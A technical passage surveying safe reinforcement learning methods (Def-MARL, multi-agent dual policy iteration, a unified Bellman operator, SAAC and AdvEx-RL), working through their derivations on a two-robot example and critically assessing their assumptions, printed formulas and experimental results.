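Zhang and colleagues designed Def-MARL for state-wise constraints on teams whose members see only their surroundings and act separately. The method avoids multipliers by rewriting the problem in what optimisation theorists call its epigraph form. Let J be the total task cost, which the team wants to minimise, and W the worst violation in a run, which must be at most 0. The epigraph form adds an allowance z for the task cost:

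minimise z, subject to: some joint policy has max(W, J − z) ≤ 0

For each allowance z, an inner problem finds the policy that minimizes max(W, J − z). An outer problem then finds the smallest z for which this minimum is 0 or less.

In the two-robot game, let J be 4 minus the reward, and let W be 1 if both robots take the ramp and −1 otherwise. Splitting up is always worse than taking the corridor together, so only two joint actions matter:

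| Allowance z | Both take the ramp | Both take the corridor | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Ramp |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Corridor |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Corridor |

The inner problem prioritizes the task when the allowance is small and safety when it is larger. The smallest allowance that works is 2, and with it the robots take the corridor. They would still take the corridor if the ramp's reward were higher, whereas a fixed penalty would have to grow with that reward to produce the same choice.

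The rewriting is exact for any set of policies, including product policies, so it has no duality gap. The robots can still get stuck in the inner problem. If both start on the ramp and only one changes its policy at a time, neither leaves until z exceeds 3, because splitting up has a task cost of 4. The outer search can raise z above 3, and the robots then reach the corridor.

Over several steps, the allowance shrinks as the team spends it. After a step with task cost l, the remaining allowance is z − l, and the combined value follows a recursion like that of the safety value:

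V(s, z) = max(C(s), V(s′, z − l))

Here C(s) is the largest violation by any agent in state s. During training, the algorithm draws starting states and allowances z at random and trains policies that take z as an input. It learns one central value function for the task cost and one for each agent's worst violation. Large values of z don't inflate the gradients because the algorithm subtracts z from the task cost, whereas a multiplier would scale the violation.

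The central value function isn't available once the agents are deployed, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the agents don't need it if no two allowances lead to the same task cost. Each agent finds the smallest allowance at which its own violation function predicts safety, and the team adopts the largest of these. The two-robot game violates the assumption because many allowances lead to the corridor, and so to the same task cost. The robots would choose an allowance z just above 1 instead of 2, but they would still take the corridor.

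### Def-MARL in simulation and on drones

The simulations covered six tasks with moving particles and three added obstacles, and two HalfCheetah tasks from Safe MAMuJoCo. Def-MARL used the same settings in all eight tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a learner that used penalty weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, and with three versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian. They trained each method with three random seeds and tested it from 32 starting conditions. Their safety rate is the share of agents that stay safe for a whole run.

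Def-MARL had safety rates near 100% in every task, about as high as the most cautious comparison methods, and its task costs were much lower than theirs. The other methods depended heavily on their settings. In a task where three agents pass through a corridor to three goals, methods with small penalty weights left one agent behind, and those with large weights ignored the goals. Two of the MAPPO-Lagrangian versions used the published learning rate of 10⁻⁷ for the multiplier, which is so small that the multiplier stayed near its starting value and was effectively a fixed penalty. The third used 0.003 and trained less smoothly than Def-MARL.

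Estimation errors can make an unsafe policy look safe. Def-MARL therefore requires the predicted violation to be at most −ξ instead of 0, on a scale where safe states score −0.5 or lower. The results for a task in which three agents form a line illustrate the trade-off:

| Required buffer ξ | Safety rate | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
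| 0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |

The main experiments used ξ = 0.4, and the agents didn't exchange their allowances. In a separate test on the six particle tasks, exchanging them changed the safety rate by about 1 percentage point at most.

Policies trained with 8 agents also worked with more agents at the same density. The safety rate was 99.8% with 32 agents and 99.5% with 512. This rate is the percentage of agents that are safe, so 99.5% of 512 leaves an average of two or three unsafe agents per run. Many of those runs would violate a rule that no agent may ever be unsafe.

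Zhang and colleagues also flew small Crazyflie drones and compared Def-MARL with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the drones. In the corridor task, three drones succeeded in all 16 runs with Def-MARL. A central planner never succeeded, because only the nearest drone headed for the goals. When each drone had a fixed goal, the central planner succeeded in 87.5% of runs and separate planners succeeded in 62.5%. With seven drones in the same space, Def-MARL succeeded in all nine runs.

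In a second task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without getting too close. With Def-MARL, they lost sight of it for 86 time steps on average, compared with 206 for the central planner and 251 for separate planners. The drones stayed safe in all 16 runs with either Def-MARL or the central planner, and in 7 with separate planners.

These samples are small for a claim of zero violations. Sixteen safe runs out of sixteen are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 17%. The theory guarantees safety only for exact value functions and optimal policies, and it leaves out noise, disturbances and communication delays.

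### A safety policy and a task policy for each agent

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, approach the same problem by learning the feasible set and the task together. Each agent has two policies. Its safety policy ignores reward and tries to keep the margin as large as possible, while its task policy pursues reward within the limits that the safety policies establish. The algorithm, multi-agent dual policy iteration, repeats four steps:

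1. Compute the safety value of the current joint safety policy. The states with a value of at least 0 form the known feasible set.
2. Let the agents update their safety policies in a random order. Each picks the action with the highest next safety value, given the latest choices of the others.
3. Outside the known feasible set, copy the safety policies into the task policies.
4. Inside the set, let the agents update their task policies in turn. Each picks the action with the highest expected return among those that keep the next state in the set, given the others' current actions.

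Updating in turn keeps the work manageable, because ten agents with five actions each compare only 50 options per state.

In step 4, an agent always has at least one permitted action. The safety values never decrease, so the known set never shrinks, and an agent's current action remains permitted after the set grows. When a state first enters the set, the agents start from the joint safety policy, which keeps the team inside the set. The agents then choose in turn, and because the earlier agents' choices were permitted, each later agent can at least keep its current action.

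Li and Azizan prove that the safety policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the safety value by changing only its own policy. The resulting feasible set may be smaller than the largest possible one and depends on the initial policies and the order of updates. In the ledge example, two robots that start without braking never find the states where braking together would keep them safe, because the algorithm can keep the current action when others are equally good. The result is still cautious, since the team pursues reward only in states identified as safe.

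The task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium. This is a constrained Nash equilibrium in which the shared state-wise constraint replaces the budget, and it too can be a poor solution. Suppose a bus and a car wait at a junction where at most one may cross. The team earns 5 if the bus crosses, 3 if the car does and 0 if both wait. If the car updates first, it crosses. The bus then can't cross without causing a collision, and the return would fall to 0 if the car waited instead, so the team stays at 3.

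The proofs assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that every agent sees the full state. The basic version also assumes deterministic dynamics. For random dynamics, Li and Azizan replace the next state's safety value with the lowest safety value among all possible next states. A state then counts as safe only if violations have probability zero.

### From the theorem to neural networks

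To make the safety value easier to learn, Li and Azizan add a discount factor γ_h between 0 and 1:

V_m(s) = γ_h · min(m(s), V_m(s′))

Discounting keeps the value negative exactly when a violation lies ahead, but moves it closer to 0 the further away the violation is. With γ_h = 0.9, a violation with margin −1 that is 50 steps away gives a value of about −0.005. Every state from which the team stays safe has a value of exactly 0, because discounting shrinks distant margins toward 0. A neural network must therefore distinguish 0 from numbers slightly below it to detect distant violations.

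The practical algorithm, MADAC, has a second problem. With continuous actions, the agents can't list the permitted ones, so each uses a multiplier to enforce the constraint. In the 2024 version, this multiplier responds to the safety value averaged over sampled states. With exact values, safe states can't offset unsafe ones in the average, because no value is above 0. But then the multiplier can never fall, which is the problem Zhang and colleagues describe for zero budgets. With estimated values, some safe states will score above 0 and can offset violations elsewhere.

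Li and Azizan tested MADAC on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant, each divided among agents in two ways. HalfCheetah, for example, had to keep its torso angle between −0.3 and 0.3 and its speed at or below 2.5. Over five seeds, MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with no more violations. On Ant, it matched the return of HASAC, a learner without safety terms, with far fewer violations.

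MADAC violated constraints while it learned. On HalfCheetah it quickly learned to run too fast and slowed down only later, so MACPO had fewer violations early in training. Unlike the two older safe methods, MADAC is built on HASAC, which may account for some of its extra reward.

### Capping the task value with the safety value

*Def-MARL* and MADAC both keep separate estimates for task and safety and combine them when they choose a policy. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put both into one value function. They study a single controller that faces the worst possible disturbance. With the disturbance left out, their recursion is

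Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · min(r, K · m(s)) + γ · min(r + E[V(s′)], K · Q_m(s, a))

Here V(s′) is the highest Q in the next state, Q_m is the safety value of taking action a and then following the current policy, and K is a scale factor. Apart from the first term, which is small when γ is near 1, the safety value caps the task value. Rewards are never negative, so a safe action has a value of at least 0. An unsafe action's value falls below 0, however much reward it brings.

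Suppose a robot can choose among three routes with task values of 10, 20 and 40 and safety values of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.2. If we ignore the first term, K = 1 gives joint values of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.2. The robot avoids the unsafe route but can't tell which of the two safe routes is better. With K = 100, the joint values are 10, 20 and −20, and the robot picks the better safe route.

K thus has to be large enough that the cap never affects safe behaviour. Rao and colleagues derive a sufficient value:

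K = (2 − γ) · R_max / ((1 − γ) · δ)

R_max is the largest reward, and δ here is the smallest safety value that any safe policy has in the viability kernel when K = 1. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. If some safe policy reaches the limit, δ is 0 and the theorem provides no finite K. Like a large penalty weight, a large K can destabilise training, so in practice the designer tunes K by trial and error.

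The algorithm updates the safety value quickly and the joint value slowly, so that the safety value keeps up with the changing policy. Rao and colleagues prove that the controller ends up with the highest return possible for a safe controller. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, actions and disturbances, and that the controller sees the full state. It also assumes that the learned values come close to values whose policy is already safe throughout the kernel. The theorem shows that learning preserves safety from that point, but not that learning reaches such values from an arbitrary start.

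The safety recursion averages over random next states, so it can make the same error as in the opening example. An action that leads to a safety value of +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1 has an average of +0.4 and looks safe. To rule this out, the proof also assumes that the safety value is clearly negative for every action that might leave the kernel. Li and Azizan's version for random dynamics doesn't need this assumption, because it would use the −5 instead of the average.

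The neural version, JointSAC, controlled simulated robots in 11 tasks while a trained disturbance worked against it. Over five training seeds with 300 test runs each, its highest average cost on any task was 0.03, on the one-legged Hopper, where its reward was 3,267. A separately trained shield had zero cost on Hopper but a reward of only 1,170. On one two-legged walking task, a multiplier method had a higher reward than JointSAC, 3,963 against 2,870, but its average cost was 0.25.

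A team under central control fits this formulation if a is the joint action, although the maximisation then runs over all joint actions. Agents that act on their own observations don't fit it, because the theory requires the full state.

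## Pushing the agent's policy away from an adversary's

Penalties, budgets and state-wise limits all measure how unsafe the agents' own behaviour is. Another approach trains an adversary policy to be as unsafe as possible and rewards the agent for acting differently from it. This reward, the repulsion term, is usually a multiple of the KL divergence between the two policies.

Pushing an agent's policy away from an adversary's began as an aid to exploration. *Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic* (Flet-Berliac et al., 2021) trained an adversary to imitate the agent and rewarded the agent for acting differently from the imitation, so that it would try things its past behaviour did not predict. Flet-Berliac's doctoral thesis, *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control, Exploration and Safety* (2021), replaced the imitator with an adversary that looks for risk. *SAAC* (Flet-Berliac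 and Basu, 2022) presents the resulting method, safe adversarially guided actor-critic. SAAC trains a single agent, so unless stated otherwise, a central controller picks the two robots' joint action in the calculations below.

### A constraint turned into a game

SAAC starts from a constrained problem in which the agent maximises its value V while keeping a risk measure ρ at or below a limit δ. The risk might be the expected number of visits to failure states, or a statistic of the return such as CVaR. The usual Lagrangian is V − β₀ρ, with β₀ as the multiplier λ.

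Flet-Berliac and Basu argue that existing ways of estimating ρ scale poorly and give noisy results. They therefore train an adversary whose value function stands in for ρ:

agent: maximise V − β₀ · V_adv

adversary: maximise V_adv

The two objectives don't add up to zero, so this is a non-zero-sum game. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which *UACER* (2025) builds on, uses a zero-sum game instead.

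As written, the agent's objective includes a penalty the agent can't change, because V_adv depends only on what the adversary does. The next step of the derivation fixes this by averaging the adversary's action values over the agent's own actions, so the penalty becomes β₀ · E[Q_adv(s, a)], where a is drawn from the agent's policy.

When the adversary has its own cost signal, Q_adv(s, a) measures the risk if the agent takes action a now and the adversary makes every later decision. That makes the penalty harsher than one based on the agent's own cost value. Suppose a robot drives along the top of a staircase and never falls, but the adversary would steer it over the edge at the next step, at a cost of 1. With γ = 0.9, the robot's own cost value is 0 and Q_adv is 0.9. At β₀ = 2, the penalty lowers the robot's objective by 1.8.

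### Deriving the repulsion term

Both players also receive an entropy bonus with temperature α₀. In any one state, with the action values held fixed, the agent maximises

E[Q] + α₀ · H(π) − β₀ · E[Q_adv]

where both averages are over actions drawn from the agent's policy π. Flet-Berliac and Basu also subtract a multiple of the adversary's entropy, which the agent can't affect.

The adversary maximises its own average of Q_adv plus α₀ times its entropy. Its optimal policy therefore has the exponential form:

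π_adv(a|s) = exp(Q_adv(s, a)/α₀) / Z_adv(s)

Taking logarithms and solving for Q_adv gives

Q_adv(s, a) = α₀ · ln π_adv(a|s) + α₀ · ln Z_adv(s)

so the penalty in the agent's objective is

−β₀ · E[Q_adv] = −α₀β₀ · E[ln π_adv] − α₀β₀ · ln Z_adv

The definition of KL divergence says that D(π‖π_adv) = E[ln π] − E[ln π_adv], and E[ln π] is −H(π). Hence −E[ln π_adv] = D(π‖π_adv) + H(π), and

−β₀ · E[Q_adv] = α₀β₀ · D(π‖π_adv) + α₀β₀ · H(π) − α₀β₀ · ln Z_adv

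The penalty equals a repulsion term plus an entropy bonus plus a number that doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Dropping that number leaves the objective

E[Q] + α · H(π) + β · D(π‖π_adv), with α = α₀(1 + β₀) and β = α₀β₀

Safety now appears only as distance from the adversary policy. But the algebra has added nothing to the original penalty, and it runs just as well backwards. The policy that maximises this objective is

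π(a|s) proportional to exp((Q(s, a) − β₀ · Q_adv(s, a))/α₀)

which is the entropy-regularised policy for a fixed penalty of weight β₀ on Q_adv. The repulsion term is a penalty rewritten, with the limits that any fixed penalty has under entropy regularisation.

The extra entropy bonus is essential to the rewriting, because a policy that maximised the divergence alone would put all its probability on whichever action the adversary is least likely to take. Since α exceeds β by α₀, the entropy bonus always outweighs this tendency. The last line of the printed derivation omits a factor of α from one of the two divergences, which changes their relative weight, but the loss that the agent's actor minimises in training has the correct scale.

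The rewriting is exact only when the adversary policy is optimal. Flet-Berliac and Basu state that with any other adversary, the repulsion objective is still a lower bound on the agent's original goal. This can't hold in general, because as the adversary policy's probability of taking an action that the agent uses approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit while the original goal stays finite.

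### Checking the equivalence on the two robots

In the two-robot game, Q_adv is the cost. At α₀ = 0.5, the optimal adversary gives (F, F) a weight of exp(1/0.5) = 7.39 and each of the other three joint actions a weight of 1. It therefore sends both robots onto the ramp with probability 7.39/10.39 = 0.711 and chooses each of the other joint actions with probability 0.096.

At β₀ = 2, the rewritten objective has α = 1.5 and β = 1. The table compares it with the original penalty objective for four joint policies.

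| Joint policy | Expected reward | Penalty form | Repulsion form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always both on the ramp | 4 | 2.00 | 4.34 |
| Always both in the corridor | 2 | 2.00 | 4.34 |
| All four joint actions equally likely | 1.5 | 1.69 | 4.03 |
| The optimal policy | 2.95 | 2.36 | 4.70 |

The last two columns differ by α₀β₀ · ln Z_adv = ln 10.39 ≈ 2.34 in every row, so both forms rank the policies identically.

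The exponential formula gives the optimal policy. At β₀ = 2, (F, F) and (S, S) each have a weight of exp(2/0.5) = 54.6, and the other two joint actions each have a weight of 1. The robots therefore take the ramp together with probability 54.6/111.2 = 0.49. At β₀ = 4, the weight of (F, F) falls to exp(0) = 1 and its probability falls to 1/57.6 = 0.017. Without any penalty, that probability would be 0.98.

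An adversary that has learned nothing gives no protection. If it picks the four joint actions at random, the repulsion term only cancels the extra entropy bonus, and the probability stays at 0.98 for any β₀.

### How SAAC trains the two policies

SAAC runs two copies of soft actor-critic (SAC), the entropy-regularised method of Haarnoja and colleagues, one for the agent and one for the adversary. Training repeats these steps:

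1. The agent acts in the environment and stores what happens in a memory.
2. On a random sample from this memory, the adversary updates its critic and then shifts its policy towards actions with a high Q_adv.
3. The algorithm adjusts β, the weight of the repulsion term.
4. The agent updates its critic and its policy, with the repulsion term in the policy's loss, and the algorithm adjusts α.

The adversary never acts. It learns from the agent's experience, so its training covers only dangers the agent has already encountered. As the agent becomes safer, the adversary also gets fewer new examples of failure.

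Step 3 resembles dual ascent, but it constrains the divergence D(π‖π_adv) and doesn't use the risk limit δ from the original problem. The algorithm raises β while the divergence is below a target and lowers it while the divergence is above. In the two-robot game with α₀ fixed at 0.5, the divergence is 0.58 at β₀ = 2 and 2.04 at β₀ = 4, so a target of 1 would lead to a weight between 2 and 4. A designer who wants at most one joint ramp trip in twenty has no direct way to turn that limit into a divergence target. *SAAC* claims that the method adds only one setting to SAC, the learning rate for β, but it also calls the target a hyperparameter.

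The printed losses depart from the derivation in another respect. They give both actors the same temperature α, whereas the derivation gives the adversary the lower temperature α₀. With a shared temperature, the same algebra turns the agent's objective into

E[Q] − (β/α) · E[Q_adv] + (α − β) · H(π), plus a constant

The weight on risk is now β/α. When β exceeds α, this weight exceeds 1 and the objective penalises randomness instead of rewarding it. The weights that make the corridor worth more than the ramp are above 2. At those weights, every deterministic joint action is a local optimum, including the ramp, so robots that start out choosing the ramp may never switch. The algorithm tunes α and β towards separate targets, so nothing keeps β below α.

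### Three adversaries and a doubtful sign

What the adversary seeks depends on the critic that the designer gives it. SAAC has three versions.

The constraint-based adversary learns from the environment's safety signal. It receives a reward of 1 when, in the paper's words, "all the constraints have been broken", and 0 otherwise. Read literally, this rule has the same problem as Tabas and colleagues' indicator for several constraints, because the adversary gets no reward when a robot breaks only one of them and so can't learn from that violation.

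The CVaR adversary uses no safety signal. It scores each action by averaging the worst quarter of the agent's return distribution and reversing the sign. Suppose one action leads to returns of 0, 8, 10 or 12 with equal probability, and another to 5, 6, 7 or 8. The averages are 7.5 and 6.5, but the worst quarters are 0 and 5, so the adversary scores the actions 0 and −5 and prefers the riskier one. At β₀ = 0.5, the agent subtracts half the adversary's score from each average, getting 7.5 − 0 = 7.5 and 6.5 + 2.5 = 9, and chooses the steadier action.

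The mean-deviation adversary also works from the agent's return. Its printed critic is

Q_adv = Q + λ · SD(Q), with λ = −1

where SD is the standard deviation and λ here is a risk setting instead of a multiplier. As printed, this adversary maximises return minus spread, so it is a cautious agent that is good at the task. The repulsion term would push the real agent away from caution.

If two actions both have an average return of 10, with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the printed formula gives them scores of 9 and 5, so the adversary prefers the steadier action. With β₀ = 1, the agent compares 10 − 9 = 1 with 10 − 5 = 5 and chooses the more volatile one. If the formula had a leading minus sign, as the CVaR critic does, the scores would be −9 and −5. The agent would then compare 19 with 15 and choose the steadier action, which is clearly the intended choice.

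Flet-Berliac's thesis has the same formula, so the sign was there from the start. The error may be only in the text, because a method that pushed the agent away from good task behaviour would probably not have achieved the good returns reported for this variant.

Even with the sign corrected, the spread may not measure risk. Flet-Berliac and Basu approximate the variance from "the state-action pairs in the current batch of samples". If this yields one number per batch, it shifts every action's score equally and does not affect the adversary's choices. The adversary would then seek only low returns, and the agent's policy would be proportional to exp((1 + β₀) · Q/α₀), which is an ordinary task policy with less randomness and no risk measure.

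### What the SAAC experiments found

The experiments used simulated walking robots with limits on their joints or posture. Flet-Berliac and Basu trained each method for a million steps with nine random seeds and counted failures throughout training. On a two-legged walker with limits on joint angles and joint speeds, they compared the three adversaries with plain SAC, which has no safety term. Learning speed in the table is how quickly a method reached the highest average return, relative to SAC.

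| Method on the walker | Failures | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 65.9 ± 17.3 | 1 |
| SAAC, constraint-based adversary | 48.7 ± 16.0 | 1.33 |
| SAAC, CVaR adversary | 54.4 ± 15.4 | 2.02 |
| SAAC, mean-deviation adversary | 19.3 ± 3.0 | 2.21 |

The mean-deviation version had 71% fewer failures than SAC, and its range is far from SAC's. The evidence for the constraint-based and CVaR versions is weaker because their ranges overlap with SAC's. If the ranges show standard deviations across the nine seeds, these versions' advantages over SAC are about 2.2 and 1.5 standard errors, respectively.

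The version with the clear advantage never receives the constraint signal. Its adversary receives only the agent's return estimates, so the result is not evidence that avoiding a policy trained to break the rules makes an agent safer. The version that tests this idea achieved much less. On a walker, falling or flailing also tends to reduce the task reward, so an agent that learns the task faster may fail less often for that reason alone.

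Flet-Berliac and Basu then tested the mean-deviation version on a four-legged robot in two tasks, one that required its body to stay upright and one that limited its joints. They compared it with SAC, TQC (which estimates the whole distribution of returns), and a version of TQC that ignores the top 16% of that distribution to make the agent more cautious.

| Method | Failures, upright task | Failures, joint task |
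|---|---|---|
| SAC | 8,444 ± 696 | 12,583 ± 997 |
| TQC | 8,298 ± 698 | 11,739 ± 996 |
| TQC, cautious version | 6,298 ± 1,079 | 9,016 ± 1,011 |
| SAAC, mean-deviation adversary | 4,633 ± 657 | 8,069 ± 803 |

SAAC had 45% fewer failures than SAC on the upright task and 36% fewer on the joint task. It also learned 1.19 and 1.27 times as fast, respectively. Its lead over cautious TQC was large on the upright task but only 10% on the joint task, where the ranges overlapped. SAAC still failed thousands of times on both tasks.

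None of the comparison methods has a cost budget, a learned multiplier or a fixed penalty for violations, so the tests can't show whether repulsion works better than the encodings it would replace. Because of the equivalence, the most informative baseline would be SAC with β₀ · Q_adv subtracted directly from its action values. If that agent did equally well, the only reason to use the repulsion term would be convenience.

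Flet-Berliac and Basu also plotted the states the walker visited, compressed from 18 dimensions to two. Between 200,000 and 600,000 steps, SAC and SAAC occupied visibly different regions. They interpreted this as SAAC keeping to safe regions, although the plot doesn't mark which regions are safe.

### AdvEx-RL keeps safety apart from the task

SAAC puts the repulsion term and the task reward into one objective. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) separates them. Its method, AdvEx-RL, uses one policy solely for the task and another solely for safety, with a shield that selects which one controls the agent.

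Training begins with the adversary, which takes its own actions in the environment and maximises the discounted cost of violations plus an entropy bonus. Unlike SAAC's adversary, it can therefore discover dangers that a competent agent would never come across. To do so, it has to cause violations on purpose, which restricts this phase to a simulator or expendable equipment.

The safety policy then learns to differ from the adversary. In the simplest version of the objective, it maximises D(π_safe‖π_adv), a choice that Rahman and colleagues support with a theorem linking greater divergence to fewer violations. To make sure that the agent also returns to safe states, they add a cost estimate, Q_est. This is the cost of the current step plus the discounted Q_adv of the safety policy's next action. The printed objective is to maximise the average of

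ln π_safe − Q_est + ln π_adv

The sign of the last term appears to be wrong. A KL divergence from the adversary contains −ln π_adv, so the plus sign rewards the safety policy for choosing what the adversary would choose. In a one-step game with a temperature of 1, ln π_adv equals Q_adv minus a constant, so the two terms that carry safety information cancel. With a minus sign, which the accompanying text implies, they add up to −2 · Q_adv plus a constant. Here too, the repulsion term is another form of cost penalty and counts the same cost a second time.

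A safety policy that practises only from safe states would learn little about getting the agent out of danger. Rahman and colleagues therefore generate runs with the adversary, the task policy or random actions, and let the safety policy take over from each state along the way, so that it trains on the kind of danger it will face later.

When the agent is in use, the adversary's critic serves as the shield. For each action a that the task policy proposes, the shield checks whether

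Q_adv(s, a) > T

for a fixed threshold T. If so, the safety policy chooses the action instead. The threshold determines how far ahead the shield reacts. Suppose γ = 0.9, a violation costs 1 and ends the run, and T = 0.5. Leaving entropy bonuses aside, an action that would let the adversary force a violation k steps later has a Q_adv of 0.9^k. This is 0.53 for k = 6 and 0.48 for k = 7, so the shield steps in when disaster could be six steps away. A lower threshold gives more warning but interrupts the task more often. Rahman and colleagues choose T separately for each environment by testing several values.

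Because the safety policy does not depend on the task, a designer can attach it to a new task policy in the same environment without retraining it. But the agent can get stuck in a loop if the task policy keeps steering it towards a hazard and the safety policy keeps steering it away. Rahman and colleagues looked for such loops of up to 20 steps in 100,000 test episodes and found none.

### AdvEx-RL under perturbation

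The main tests used three navigation tasks (a maze and two obstacle courses) in which a violation ended the episode. Rahman and colleagues compared AdvEx-RL with seven methods. Unlike the SAAC experiments, the comparison included a fixed reward penalty, a Lagrangian method, and Recovery RL, which, like AdvEx-RL, switches to a separate policy when danger is near.

Without interference, the other methods were about as safe as they could be. Rahman and colleagues then disturbed the agents' actions at increasing rates, either at random or with actions chosen to do harm, and averaged the results over 100 test episodes. Most of the other methods deteriorated sharply, particularly under the harmful actions, while AdvEx-RL's safety score stayed above 75% throughout. AdvEx-RL also held up best on one of the obstacle courses when the dynamics varied ten times as much as in training. Recovery RL came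 second, which Rahman and colleagues suggest may be due to the expert demonstrations of unsafe behaviour in its training.

The safety score is the share of the maximum episode length that passes before a violation, or 100% if there is none, so it doesn't measure how many episodes ended in a violation. An agent that crashes three-quarters of the way through every episode scores 75%, and so does an agent that crashes at the very start of one episode in four and is safe in the rest.

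The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of divergence. AdvEx-RL combines an adversary's critic, a shield and a safety policy, and the first two could work with any sensible rescue policy. Plain SAC, which has no safety measures, was also reasonably safe under perturbation, so part of AdvEx-RL's robustness may come from its SAC-trained task policy. Robustness also depends on where the disturbance occurs, because a shield can replace a corrupted action only if the corruption happens before the shield's check. An attacker who could alter the safety policy's own actions would bypass it.

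Keeping the policies separate makes it easy to tell which one produced an action. Rahman and colleagues gave 41 online workers graphs that showed when and why the safety policy took over, and about 73% correctly described how it protected the agent.

### Repulsion in a team

Both methods control one agent. Rahman and colleagues listed extending AdvEx-RL to multiple agents as future work, but no multi-agent version of either method seems to have appeared by October 2026.

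More recent work requires the agent to withstand the adversary, whereas SAAC and AdvEx-RL reward it for being unlike the adversary. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) comes closest to those two because it trains several attackers and defenders together. The attackers first learn from examples of jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a language model break its rules. The defenders then improve by facing attacks that keep changing, and the method's overview includes no term for distance from the attackers' policies. In *MAGICS* (2024), the adversary is a disturbance that acts on a robot while the robot learns to stay safe. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) lets the adversary's policy influence the next state and still requires the agent to satisfy its safety constraint. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement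 Learning* uses adversaries to attack teams.

The derivation extends to teams because it holds for any policy π, including a product policy, as long as the adversary has a joint policy over all the agents' actions. SAAC needs its adversary only in training, so a central adversary would fit centralised training with decentralised execution. The team would maximise the same penalised objective, but only over product policies.

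This restriction changes the outcome for the two robots. At β₀ = 2 and α₀ = 0.5, a robot whose partner takes the ramp with probability x gets 2x from the ramp and 2(1 − x) from the corridor, after the penalty. Under the exponential policy, its log-odds of taking the ramp are (2x − 2(1 − x))/0.5 = 8x − 4. If both robots take the ramp with the same probability, x = 0.5 is a solution but is unstable at this temperature, and the stable solutions are x = 0.979 and x = 0.021. Robots that learn separately therefore both take the ramp in either 96% or 0.05% of runs, depending on where they start, while a central controller with the same weight has both take it in 49%.

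Giving each robot its own adversary would be simpler, but the penalty for taking the ramp would no longer depend on what the other robot does. The joint adversary sends each robot up the ramp with probability 0.81. Pushing each robot away from this individual policy with β = 1 penalizes the ramp by ln(0.81/0.19), or about 1.4, relative to the corridor. This penalty applies even when the robot's partner is in the corridor and there is no danger.

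AdvEx-RL would have the same problem when it uses its shield after training. A robot can't check its choice of the ramp against the threshold until it knows what its partner is about to do.

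## When distance from an adversary implies safety

A repulsion term rewards distance from an adversary policy, but the designer wants low cost. The derivation of SAAC shows when greater distance also means lower cost. If the adversary is soft-optimal, meaning that its policy has the exponential form used in that derivation, each extra unit of divergence from it lowers the agent's average Q_adv by exactly α₀, for a given entropy of the agent's policy.

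In a state with one safe action and one hazard that costs 1, the adversary chooses the hazard with probability 0.73 when α₀ = 1. An agent that always takes the hazard has a divergence of 0.31 from the adversary, and one that always takes the safe action has a divergence of 1.31. The difference of 1 equals the difference in cost.

The full objective gives a usable guarantee if α = α₀(1 + β₀) and β = α₀β₀, as in the derivation. Suppose an unsafe action is worth at most G more to the agent than a safe one, and its Q_adv is at least Δ higher. The agent then takes the unsafe action at most ε times as often as the safe one if

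β₀ ≥ (G + α₀ · ln(1/ε)) / Δ

For the two robots under central control, the ramp's reward is 2 higher than the corridor's and its cost is 1 higher. With α₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, β₀ must be at least 4.3. All of this assumes that the adversary is soft-optimal, that Q_adv is high for every hazard, and that α and β keep their derived relation.

### Hazards the adversary neglects

Suppose an adversary chooses hazard H1 with probability 0.98, and hazard H2 and the safe action S with probability 0.01 each. Each hazard has a cost of 1.

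| The agent always chooses | Divergence from the adversary | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| H2 | 4.6 | 1 |
| S | 4.6 | 0 |

Repulsion keeps the agent away from H1 but can't separate H2 from S, so the choice between them depends on reward. If H2 has a slightly higher reward, increasing β doesn't help. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, proves the corresponding result for policies that stay close to a reference instead of far from an adversary. If the reference policy gives two outputs the same probability, only their rewards determine which one the trained model prefers.

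For a soft-optimal adversary, equal probabilities mean equal values of Q_adv, so the critic in this example has learned nothing about H2. The cost signal may omit H2, or the adversary may never have encountered it. SAAC's adversary learns only about hazards that the agent has already tried. AdvEx-RL's adversary explores on its own, but once it has found H1, it tries H2 in only one of every hundred attempts.

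An accurate critic isn't sufficient either, because the repulsion term uses the adversary's action probabilities. Suppose H1 has a cost of 1, H2 has a cost of 0.5, and α₀ = 0.1. The soft-optimal adversary chooses H2 with probability 0.0067 and S with probability 0.000045, which makes S more distant by 5. If the adversary's network gives both actions a probability of 0.0034, every probability is within 0.0034 of the correct value, but the difference of 5 disappears. The divergence depends most on the probabilities of actions the adversary rarely takes, which are the actions with the least training data. Subtracting β₀ · Q_adv directly from the agent's action values would avoid this source of error.

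### Risk measured for somebody else's future

Ignoring entropy bonuses, Q_adv is the expected cost of an action if a cost-maximising adversary makes every later decision, so it is at least as high as the agent's own expected cost for the same action. Limiting the average of Q_adv in the starting state would therefore also limit the agent's cost value.

However, Q_adv can rank actions wrongly. Suppose a robot has two equally rewarding routes. One runs along the top of the staircase described earlier, where the robot's own expected cost is 0 but Q_adv is 0.9. The other crosses a wet patch where any driver slips with probability 0.5, at a cost of 1, and faces no other danger. On this route, the expected cost and Q_adv are both 0.5. At β₀ = 2, the penalties are 1.8 for the staircase and 1.0 for the wet patch, so the robot crosses the wet patch and slips half the time.

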